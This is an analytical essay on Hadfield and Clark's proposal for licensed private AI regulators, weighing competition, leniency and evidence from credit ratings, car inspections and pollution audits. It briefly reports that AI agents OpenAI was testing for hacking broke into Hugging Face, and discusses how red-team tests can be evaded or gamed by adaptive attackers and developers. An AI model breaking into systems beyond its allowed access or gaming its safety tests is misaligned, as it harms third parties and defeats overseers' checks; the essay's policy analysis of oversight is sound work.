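# Regulatory markets: Hadfield and Clark's proposal for government-licensed private AI regulators

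## What Hadfield and Clark propose and how licensing would work

In a regulatory market, companies must buy regulation from one of several government-licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, want governments to set up such markets for artificial intelligence. Government would set the goals of the regulation, and the private regulators would decide how to meet them and could lose their licenses if they fell short. The fullest statement of the idea is Hadfield and Clark's article *Regulatory Markets* (2026), in the law journal *Jurimetrics*.

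The idea began outside AI. Hadfield, then a professor of law and economics at the University of Southern California, set it out in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World* as a way for law to keep up with a global, digital economy. Her conference abstract *Superregulation* (June 2017) already describes the core of the idea. Private regulators compete for business, while government approves them and judges them by results, which makes it "a regulator of regulators".

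The first version of the proposal about AI was Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a preprint dated December 2019 and posted the following month. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and Hadfield, who had moved to the University of Toronto, was also advising the company. In April 2023 they released a rewritten version under a new title. By then Clark had left to co-found Anthropic, while Hadfield was still a senior policy adviser to OpenAI, and they disclosed both ties in their acknowledgments. *Jurimetrics* had accepted the article by April 2024, according to Hadfield's (2024) curriculum vitae, but did not publish it until its winter 2026 issue. Hadfield's current curriculum vitae (2026) lists a chair at Johns Hopkins University, a part-time research post at Google and, since 2025, an advisory role at Fathom, an AI policy organization. Clark became Anthropic's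 head of public benefit in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026).

At every stage of the AI proposal, at least one of its authors has worked for a company that it would regulate. Clark's employer would be one of the private regulators' customers. These ties are not an argument against the proposal.

### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark start from two complaints about how governments regulate AI now. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that governments struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements fast enough. A statute can say that an AI system must be "fair", but there are many statistical measures of fairness and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Canada's toy rules, by contrast, give manufacturers a specific test. A doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second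 of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. AI developers have no such test for "explainable" or "robust". In the Hear This Idea interview *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, Hadfield said that nobody knows which laws to pass or how to write them, and that they would be out of date immediately.

Most governments have hoped that standards bodies would fill the gap. The best known is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a private nonprofit whose committees of industry experts write technical standards. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard will be presumed to comply with the law. Britain and the United States encourage companies to use standards but don't require it.

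Hadfield and Clark think this will fix neither deficit. Their example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI inside an organization. A company that follows it must adopt a responsible-AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess its impact against those objectives, make sure its staff are competent, and keep documents and logs. The company still decides how fair a system has to be, and by which measure and test, so two firms could both conform and sell systems that treat people very differently.

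Suppose ISO did write the numbers. Then the second complaint, the democratic deficit, would bite harder, because engineers who mostly work for the companies that will use the standard would be deciding how much discrimination or danger the public should put up with. The public often cannot even read the result without paying. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, under a license that forbade them to share the texts. (In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the public must have free access to European standards that give companies a way to show compliance with EU law.)

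Hadfield and Clark object to leaving the choice to private bodies at all, so opening up the committees would not satisfy them. Letting engineers standardize screw threads, or letting the private Franklin Institute write safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836, did no harm because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination, and elsewhere in the economy they settle it through legislation, regulators, judges and juries.

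The democratic complaint seems stronger than the technical one, because the article's own survey of AI law includes something close to a counterexample to the latter. A Chinese standards committee has turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into tests. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should not, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Hadfield and Clark note that the effect on the systems' quality and cost is still unknown, and they suggest that a one-party state with direct reach into its companies can move faster. Still, a standards body can evidently set numerical thresholds once a government has decided what it wants, so Western governments may partly lack the willingness to choose.

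### How the proposal differs from other kinds of regulation

The difference lies in who does what.

| Approach | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the method | Who checks the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation | Government | Government | Government |
| Self-regulation | The company or its industry | The company or its industry | The company or its industry |
| Performance-based regulation | Government | The company | Government |
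| Regulatory market | Government | A licensed private regulator | The private regulator, under government audit |

Direct regulation, also called command-and-control, suffers from the technical deficit, while self-regulation suffers from the democratic deficit. Clark and Hadfield illustrated the gap in resources between government and industry with 2017 budgets. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation, which by its own account supplied 83% of funding for computer science research, spent about $6 billion in total. Neither sum was for regulation, so the comparison shows only where the money and the engineers are.

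The proposal most closely resembles performance-based regulation, in which government sets a required result, such as an accident rate or a limit on the release of toxins, and lets the regulated company decide how to achieve it. The company then has an incentive to choose the cheapest method that will pass. Hadfield and Clark would instead give that decision to an independent organization whose only business is regulating. This private regulator would also differ from an ordinary auditor, who checks a company against rules somebody else wrote, because it would write the requirements itself. Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of profit would draw investors and engineers into doing this well.

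### From outcome to revocation

The government first defines an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Officials set it through ordinary public procedures. This step is supposed to remedy the democratic deficit, because private regulators have no say over the goal. The legislature also has to empower an agency to license private regulators, and it has to pass a law requiring the targets, meaning the companies and other organizations it wants regulated, to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator.

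For-profit and nonprofit organizations then apply for licenses to regulate. Each has to show in advance that its methods can achieve the outcome. The agency licenses several regulators in each field, and one regulator may hold licenses from many governments. As an example, Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators that aim to make facial recognition work similarly for different demographic groups. Three audit companies' training data, three run statistical tests on the systems in use, and one convenes jury-like panels to judge test cases. One country licenses all seven. Another lacks confidence in qualitative methods, so it leaves out the regulator that uses panels. A third country leaves out the three that look only at training data.

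The illustration shows how a company could satisfy several countries with one regulator while each country kept its own goals. Its imaginary governments also judge methods, because they cannot see results clearly enough. A government that could measure the outcome directly would have little reason to rule out a method.

Once the agency has issued licenses, each target must sign a contract with a licensed regulator of its choice, and may switch later. Hadfield and Clark expect targets to compare regulators on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because every licensed regulator must deliver the same outcome. This assumes that regulators will still deliver that outcome under commercial pressure to be lenient.

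The private regulator gets its authority from the contract and from powers that government delegates. It can write rules, monitor compliance and collect fines, much as a public agency would. Hadfield and Clark also want it to use regulatory technology, meaning tools that do some of the regulating, rather than rely on written rules alone. A regulator of self-driving cars might demand access to the data the vehicles produce and use machine learning to identify behavior that makes accidents more likely. It could then require the company to assess the risk, or it might have the technical means to change the cars' algorithms itself.

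Government audits the regulators. It could track accident rates to check whether one regulator's clients have too many accidents, or examine random samples of bank transactions for money laundering. It could also stage its own attacks on a system to test the regulator's safeguards. If a regulator fails, government may put conditions on its license, suspend it, or revoke it. Hadfield and Clark think this could be easier than regulating every company directly, since government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

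The threat of revoking a regulator's license is believable only if its clients can switch to another regulator and officials actually monitor its work. Hadfield and Clark cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and Boeing's 737 MAX as cases in which governments relied on others to do the checking and then neglected to oversee them.

### The example of bioweapon risk

In the 2019 preprint, Hadfield and Clark worked through the case of commercial drones whose AI an attacker might fool. Their 2026 article uses a more serious example, the risk that someone misuses a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to create biological weapons. The regulatory technology here is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent. AI companies already do this and hire outsiders to help, so government would be licensing an existing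 trade.

The government would first announce the date by which it expects to license independent red-teaming companies, and the deadline by which every developer of a frontier model, open or closed, must have a paid contract with a license holder. The announcement is meant to bring funding to red-teaming. Hadfield and Clark expect nonprofit research groups that do this kind of testing either to attract much larger donations or to become companies and raise capital.

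An expert group would then act as the licensing agency. It would begin with one general principle, that an applicant's work must warrant "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attempts to extend what non-state actors could already do. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, vulnerable and state of the art. They would advise likely applicants early, rule on the first batch of applications, and then re-examine license holders, quite often at first. As they learned more, they would add qualitative requirements or specific metrics to the principle.

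This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows the right number. But it leaves the expert group to decide how much risk the public should bear, which is the kind of decision Hadfield and Clark don't want engineers at ISO to make. They would have to argue that these experts work for a public agency and that an elected government answers for their decisions.

### Measuring harms that almost never happen

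The scheme's weakest step is measuring outcomes when the harm is rare or catastrophic. Car crashes are frequent enough that a regulator builds up a record, but catastrophes leave no such record until it is too late for revoking a license to undo the harm. If a careless regulator's clients run a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.99^5, or about 95%. At the end of a five-year license, the careless regulator would therefore nearly always look as good as a careful one.

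Government therefore has to rely on tests, and simple arithmetic limits what a clean set of tests can show. Assume that the tests are independent and that each one fails with the same unknown probability *p*. The chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

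When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean tests show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Correctly refusing all 500 questions in a Chinese-style test bank would show a rate below 0.6%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still fail about a hundred times in a million attempts.

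Software can run 30,000 short queries cheaply enough, but that many tests would cost far more if each needed a skilled person for several days, as a realistic attempt at serious misuse might.

This is the favorable case, because it assumes that the attempts a model meets in use resemble those in the test. Attackers instead search for an input that works, learn from each refusal, and can reuse or share whatever they find. A weakness that random testing would hit once in a million tries may be the only one that matters. Thirty thousand clean tests limit the likely failure rate only for the kinds of input the tester thought to try, not for those a determined person can find by searching. This happened in the research that Clark and Hadfield drew on for their drone example, where researchers proposed a series of defenses against adversarial inputs and others showed how those defenses could fail.

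The company under test can adapt as well. Clark and Hadfield recall carmakers whose software detected emissions tests and adjusted the car's performance to beat them, as in the Volkswagen diesel scandal. They suggest that a private regulator could keep a set of attacks secret from its clients, which would make it harder for developers to prepare for the test. This would not help against attacks the regulator has not thought of.

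Hadfield and Clark rely on the expert group's judgment, revised as attacks and defenses change, and do not claim to have a number that solves this problem. This may be the best answer available, and a conventional agency would face the same problem. But it changes what a license means. Government checks results for car accidents, whereas for bioweapon risk it checks whether experts find a tester's methods convincing. The assurance that regulators will not compete by being lenient is then only as good as those experts' judgment.

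Hadfield and Clark concede that government could not oversee private regulators without more technical experts of its own. The concession is more important than its place late in the article suggests, because government's lack of technical skill is a main reason for having private regulators at all. They also accept that the market might make these experts easier to recruit but would not solve the problem. The 2023 version included neither this concession nor the bioweapon example. A licensing group that has to decide whether a red team's work is state of the art needs people who could do that work themselves, and both the AI companies and the new private regulators would be trying to hire the same people. Oversight would also need a solid public budget, even though targets would pay part of the cost of regulation through their fees.

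## Competition among private regulators: why it is wanted and when it fails

Hadfield and Clark want several private regulators for AI companies in each field, rather than one contractor hired by the government, because they expect competition to improve regulation. These regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they achieve public goals, because the license is meant to set the outcomes they must deliver.

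Suppose two licensed regulators of self-driving cars both keep accidents below the required rate, but one takes a month to approve a software update and the other takes a day. Carmakers will prefer the faster one, and the slower one will have to build better tools or lose clients. If the faster regulator instead saves time by skipping half the tests, carmakers will still prefer it unless government notices and takes away its license. The license therefore maintains quality only to the extent that government can detect a regulator that falls short.

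### What competition is for

Competition among private regulators is meant mainly to attract investment in regulatory technology. Hadfield and Clark point out that billions go into making AI more capable, while little goes into tools for governing it. They cite a 2024 estimate by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. They think hiring more engineers into government would not be enough, because public agencies are badly placed to take the financial risks that new technology requires. Venture capitalists could back several regulatory methods at once and accept that some will fail.

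Hadfield and Clark also want to draw experts out of AI companies. The engineers who built a self-driving car may be the best people to design the tools that keep it safe, and a regulatory market would let them start a business designing those tools. Staff at a medical device company might work out how to demonstrate safety with simulated data instead of human trials.

Some experts have already left AI companies to work on oversight. Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, founded METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes another former employee, who now calls for independent safety audits of frontier models. Both founded nonprofits, so some people will leave for this work without the profits of a regulatory market. Profits might attract many more, but this is only a reasonable guess. People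 could also move the other way, since a regulator's staff may hope for jobs at the companies they regulate. Hadfield and Clark list overlapping professional networks among the ways that industries capture regulators.

### Choosing a regulator for the markets it opens

Hadfield and Clark's facial recognition example also shows how competition would work across borders. Regulators 1 to 3 audit training data, Regulators 4 to 6 use statistical tests, and Regulator 7 uses jury-like panels. In the example, Canada licenses all seven regulators, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the training-data audits. A company then chooses its regulator partly by where it wants to sell.

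| Company | Regulator it hires | Method it must satisfy | Where it can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | Audit of training data | Canada, Japan |
| Y | 4 | Statistical tests | Canada, Japan, UAE |
| Z | 7 | Jury-like panels | Canada, UAE |

A private regulator licensed in both Canada and Japan might have to require a different demographic mix of training data for each country, but a company would still deal with one regulator and one method. Hadfield and Clark see this as an alternative to international agreements on common rules. As a warning about such agreements, they cite an effort to harmonize medical device regulation that began in 1992 and failed after twenty years. A poorer country could also save money by relying on regulators that richer countries already oversee.

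Hadfield and Clark suggest that if Company Z wants to enter Japan, it could hire Regulator 6 as well. But all three countries license Regulator 6, so Company Z would have little reason to keep paying Regulator 7. A company that wants one regulator for all three markets can choose from only three of the seven. Every country that rejects a method therefore also reduces competition in the others. This could raise standards if the demanding country is a large market, or it could drive out a good method that one large country distrusts.

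### The pull toward leniency

A company buys regulation because it has to, and a strict regulator slows it down and reduces its sales. In *Both Eyes Open*, a game-theory study of regulatory markets, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) expect that AI companies would pay more to regulators they think will judge them favorably.

Reputation, however, gives private regulators a reason to be strict. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system might trust a product more if a demanding regulator had approved it, and the developer would then pay for strictness. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* makes a similar case for a marketplace that rewards rigor and serves customers who rely on trusted assessments. In such a market, regulators would compete on quality above the minimum that a license requires. This should work best where customers would suffer from a bad product and can tell a good assessment from a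 poor one. It offers much less protection against the misuse of a model to make biological weapons, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

Where reputation is too weak to discipline private regulators, the design of the market has to. Hadfield and Clark name several ways the market could fail. There may be too few targets to support several regulators. One regulator may win too much of the market, or switching may cost so much that dissatisfied targets stay. Regulators may collude with one another. To win business, they may also help targets cheat on the government's goals, which would be capture of a private regulator.

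Hadfield and Clark suggest addressing the first group of problems with antitrust law, limits on market share and rules that make it cheaper to switch regulators. One such rule might require a regulator to hand over its test data in a form that the client's next regulator can use. To counter capture, they rely on government to monitor results and threaten regulators' licenses, and they expect regulators to expose rivals who cheat.

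Competing regulators have a motive to report one another, but they may lack the evidence because they have no access to the systems of each other's clients. A regulator is most likely to find what a competitor missed when a client switches to it from that competitor, which is another reason to make switching easy and test data portable. It may also hesitate to complain if companies prefer regulators who keep quiet. And with only three or four regulators in a field, each might find it safer not to report the others.

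Bova and colleagues argue that a company would find it harder to capture many private regulators than a single public one. That is true if the company needs approval from most of them, but under Hadfield and Clark's proposal it needs only one regulator in each market, which it chooses. So having more regulators may make it easier to find a lenient one. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

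### Frontier AI has few customers

Frontier AI has too few developers for private regulators to compete easily. METR names five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Suppose these were the only companies to regulate and no regulator could serve more than two of them. There would have to be at least three regulators, and each would lose about half or all of its business if one client left. If there were only three and one lost its license, the other two could serve only four of the five developers, so the government would need a fourth regulator to make its threat to revoke licenses believable.

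Hadfield and Clark expect a global market to bring scale, but this would help less in frontier AI than in facial recognition, because the same few frontier developers sell in many countries. Regulators might do better by also serving the many companies that build products on frontier models, so that no regulator depends on a single developer to survive.

An investigator can depend on a company for things other than money. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the agents' behavior. Two staff members from the nonprofit METR and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days for METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000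 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, largely because it needed AI to read some 1,300 very long transcripts.

OpenAI also set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from the removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but says it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

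This is evidence of pressure on an organization that had no fee to lose. METR relied on OpenAI for access, and future access depends on goodwill. A licensed regulator with a legal right to a company's data would escape some of that pressure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers part of this protection. Fortune reports that it expects developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. A private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's market would have stronger powers than METR, but it would also need the company's business.

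### Paying regulators to stay alert

Bova and colleagues used a mathematical model to study how government should pay private regulators. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A regulator can be high-quality, spending money on tools and staff that catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or low-quality, spending nothing extra and catching none. Companies see which kind of regulator they have, then race one another to develop a valuable AI system. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a high-quality regulator.

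In the main example, the prize is worth 100 per period and safety measures cost 1. Two safe companies have equal chances of winning, so each expects 50 − 1 = 49. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast and beats a safe rival, but it has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. It expects 100 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 60, while the safe rival loses 1. If both are unsafe, each expects 30. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by skipping safety whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if neither skipped it.

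A high-quality regulator slows any unsafe company it catches to half the safe speed. An unsafe company racing a safe one then expects a payoff of 44, less than the 49 it would get by being safe. Safety also becomes the better choice against an unsafe rival.

The players learn by imitation. Now and then one regulator or company tries a new strategy, and others tend to copy it if it pays better. The model treats these experiments as so rare that each new strategy either takes over its whole population or dies out before anyone tries another. In a population of *N* players, the chance that it takes over is

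1 / [1 + Σⱼ exp(−β Σₖ *f*(*k*))]

Here *f*(*k*) is the new strategy's advantage in payoff when *k* players use it, and β, set at 0.02, is how strongly players respond to that advantage. The outer sum runs over *j* from 1 to *N* − 1, and the inner sum over *k* from 1 to *j*. A strategy with no advantage has a 1 in 50 chance of taking over a population of 50, and an advantage raises that chance. Bova and colleagues used these chances to calculate how much time the market would spend in each combination of strategies.

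They compared two ways for government to pay regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator but takes the money back if it misses unsafe conduct that it should have caught. If the government pays 1.2 per company and high quality costs an extra 1, regulators earn the following.

| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
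|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because of the companies in the last row. A good regulator deters them from acting unsafely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then stops spending on quality, and the companies become unsafe again. In the long run, no regulator in the model invests in quality, and companies act as if the market did not exist.

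The example is not an entirely fair test of bounties because its bounty is so small. A payment of 1.2 with a 60% detection rate brings in 0.72 on average, which would not cover the cost of 1 even if every company were unsafe. A bounty above about 1.67 would cover it in that case. But a larger bounty would not help a regulator whose clients behave safely whenever it is watching, because it would still have no violations to catch. Bova and colleagues add that bounties might tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate violations.

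Under vigilant incentives, a high-quality regulator facing the same companies earns 0.2, while a low-quality one earns 0. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of high quality, which is 1 here. High-quality regulators become common where companies would otherwise take risks that leave them all worse off. Some regulators still slack because, once companies are safe out of habit, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2 (first row of the table). Regulators then grow complacent, and unsafe conduct can return.

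Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government regulator that has the same 60% detection rate. The government deterred more unsafe conduct, but it also slowed companies down in cases where the model's assumptions made the risk worth taking, and the market did much better overall. That result depends heavily on who a disaster harms. In the basic model, a disaster harms only the company that caused it, so if skipping safety makes development four times as fast, even a 50% chance of disaster is worth taking. When Bova and colleagues added harm to the public equal to 20% of the benefit of getting the technology early, overregulation stopped being an important concern, which removed most of the market's advantage over government.

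The model tests the government's payment scheme, and the result supports paying regulators for deterring violations rather than for catching them. Its largest omission for Hadfield and Clark's proposal is that companies are assigned a regulator and cannot choose one, so it cannot show whether competition for clients would reward leniency. It also leaves out regulatory capture and differences between countries' rules.

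Even that result assumes the government always discovers what a regulator missed. Suppose instead that it discovers a miss with probability *q*. If companies behave only when watched, a careful regulator earns *g* − 1, where *g* is the payment and 1 is the cost of being careful. A careless regulator earns *g*(1 − *q*) on average, so being careful pays only if *g* is greater than 1/*q*. If the government finds one miss in ten, the payment must exceed 10 instead of 1. Revoking a license could serve the same purpose with a smaller payment, because the regulator would lose years of future income as well as one payment. But no penalty works if *q* is close to zero, as it may be for catastrophic risks.

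### Taking the choice away from companies

If companies will look for lenient regulators and government cannot reliably detect leniency, the obvious remedy is to stop letting companies choose who oversees them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits, funded by an opt-in fee on companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a related approach, a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit. Pooled funding keeps an assessor from depending on one company's payment, but companies could still shop for an easy assessor unless another body assigns one.

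Assigning companies to regulators would suit frontier AI, where a handful of developers could otherwise play regulators off against each other. But it would remove much of what Hadfield and Clark want from a market. A regulator that worked faster or more cheaply would not win more clients, so investors would have less reason to pay for its research. Companies could no longer leave a slow or incompetent regulator, and would have to hope that the clearinghouse noticed the problem.

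The clearinghouse could restore some competition by giving more work to better auditors. To identify them, it could plant known faults in test systems and see which auditors find them. Auditors would then have a reason to improve even when the companies they audit are behaving well. The clearinghouse should not simply count the violations auditors find, because that would amount to a bounty, and Bova and colleagues warn against reputation systems that work this way. The opt-in fee is a weaker point, because a company that feared a strict auditor could presumably stay out. Hadfield and Clark's requirement that every target buy regulation would prevent this, and their argument for compulsory purchase does not depend on the company choosing the seller.

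## Evidence from industries that already rely on private inspectors and raters

Governments already rely on private organizations to inspect or rate companies in many industries, usually at the companies' expense. Clark and Hadfield examine four cases in their 2019 preprint. They treat credit ratings and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings, and medical device audits and the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales as more hopeful examples. None of these case studies measures whether private inspectors become lenient to please their customers, but economists have tested this directly for bond ratings, car inspections and pollution audits.

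### Competition: credit ratings and car inspections

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's at first sold ratings to investors, who wanted accurate ones. In the 1930s US regulators began to use the ratings in their own rules, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds the agencies considered speculative. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission tied the capital that brokers must hold to ratings from a few agencies it recognized, and many other financial rules followed. In the same decade the agencies started charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds. Issuers now needed good ratings to reach many buyers, and they were paying the agencies that decided those ratings.

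Government had created this demand without overseeing the agencies. The SEC shielded them from lawsuits by investors who relied on their ratings, and courts accepted that free speech protected ratings as opinions. These protections covered the raters, whereas recent AI bills would protect the companies that pass an assessment. Congress gave the SEC more power over the agencies in 2006 but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. In the 2008 crisis, the agencies cut whole classes of mortgage securities from AAA, the top grade, to junk almost overnight.

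Clark and Hadfield conclude from the case of the credit rating agencies that government must oversee private regulators properly and be able to manage without any one of them. The SEC could not credibly threaten to withdraw its recognition of the agencies because so many rules depended on their ratings. Clark and Hadfield also conclude that a market for private regulators needs more competition, because Moody's and S&P dominated the ratings market. This second conclusion is doubtful, because bond ratings seem to have become worse when competition increased.

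The new competitor was Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could compare the two older agencies' ratings across industries, using about 19,600 ratings of firms and 369,000 ratings of individual bonds from 1995 to 2006. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), about one firm in five got a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The effect fell to one firm in nine, with weaker statistical support, after they controlled for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics. For individual bonds, the effect was about one in 17.

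The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so agencies put less effort into accuracy. Issuers could not easily have caused this by shopping for a lenient rater, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all corporate bonds sold publicly in the US whether or not the issuer pays. AI companies in a regulatory market could choose their regulator, which would add a second pressure toward leniency.

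This evidence has limits. Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Becker and Milbourn tested and rejected several explanations of this kind, but Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the result because of this concern in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Becker and Milbourn's study also leaves out the mortgage securities that failed in 2008. A new competitor does not always have the same effect, either. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite research in which competition made stock analysts more accurate. Investors pay those analysts indirectly and can soon check their short-term forecasts, while a bond may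 not mature until ten or twenty years after its first rating.

Car inspections provide cleaner evidence. New York State licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price, so they cannot compete by charging less. Most also repair cars, and a loyal customer is worth far more to them than the test fee of $11 or $27. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a station that had failed their car. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points with the fullest controls for differences between cars and neighborhoods. Estimates ranged from 0.07 to 0.12 points depending on the controls. About 7% of cars failed, so each additional station meant that roughly one in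 every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed was passed.

To check whether competition caused the leniency, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that cities, universities and utilities owned and used only for their own vehicles. These stations had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Among the stations open to the public, competition raised pass rates most for the cars whose results were easiest to fake.

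The effect of each rival is small compared with the amount of cheating other researchers have found. Studies of an older kind of emissions test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Reducing the number of competitors would therefore probably leave most of the cheating in place, because any station that depends on repeat business has a reason to please its customers. The threat of losing a license did not end the leniency either. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of stations, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109.

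A private AI regulator might do better than a garage because it would have no repair business to protect and could compete on price and speed instead of leniency. But Bennett and colleagues also found that new stations, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, became more lenient in response to competition than established ones did. In a new market for AI regulation, every regulator would be in that position.

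### Payment: pollution audits in Gujarat

The clearinghouse proposal would take the choice of auditor away from AI companies, and a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar change. Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a certified private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

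In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers then repeated a fifth of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

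Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed one. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

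This trial is the strongest evidence in the group because random assignment rules out most other explanations and the researchers measured the effect on pollution itself. However, it made several changes at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Hadfield and Clark could argue for keeping that choice and adding repeat tests and pay for accuracy, which would fit Bova and colleagues' finding that government should reward regulators for being vigilant. Duflo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would be enough. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and random checks alone would deter them only weakly.

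The trial also shows that a government cannot tell from price alone why audits have become cheaper. Audits in Gujarat became cheaper because auditors skipped the work, while in Hadfield and Clark's market a lower price is supposed to reflect better technology. Gujarat's auditors used established methods to measure known pollutants, whereas AI regulators would need to invent better methods. The trial therefore does not show whether auditors who cannot choose their clients would have any reason to do so.

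### Government oversight: Boeing, medical devices and lawyers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' engineers for part of its certification work. The agency used to appoint these engineers, who reported to it even though the manufacturer paid them. Under a later program, an office inside the manufacturer selected and managed them. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after new flight-control software behaved in ways that Boeing had documented poorly and pilots had not trained for. Clark and Hadfield cite press reports that Boeing managers had discouraged staff from reporting problems with the software, and that FAA managers had pressed their own staff to approve parts of the plane quickly.

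Government investigators had warned about this kind of oversight for years. In 2012 they confirmed complaints that FAA managers had overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing accountable. In 2015 they reported that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing workers acting on the FAA's behalf and had reviewed the work of only 9 of them in a year.

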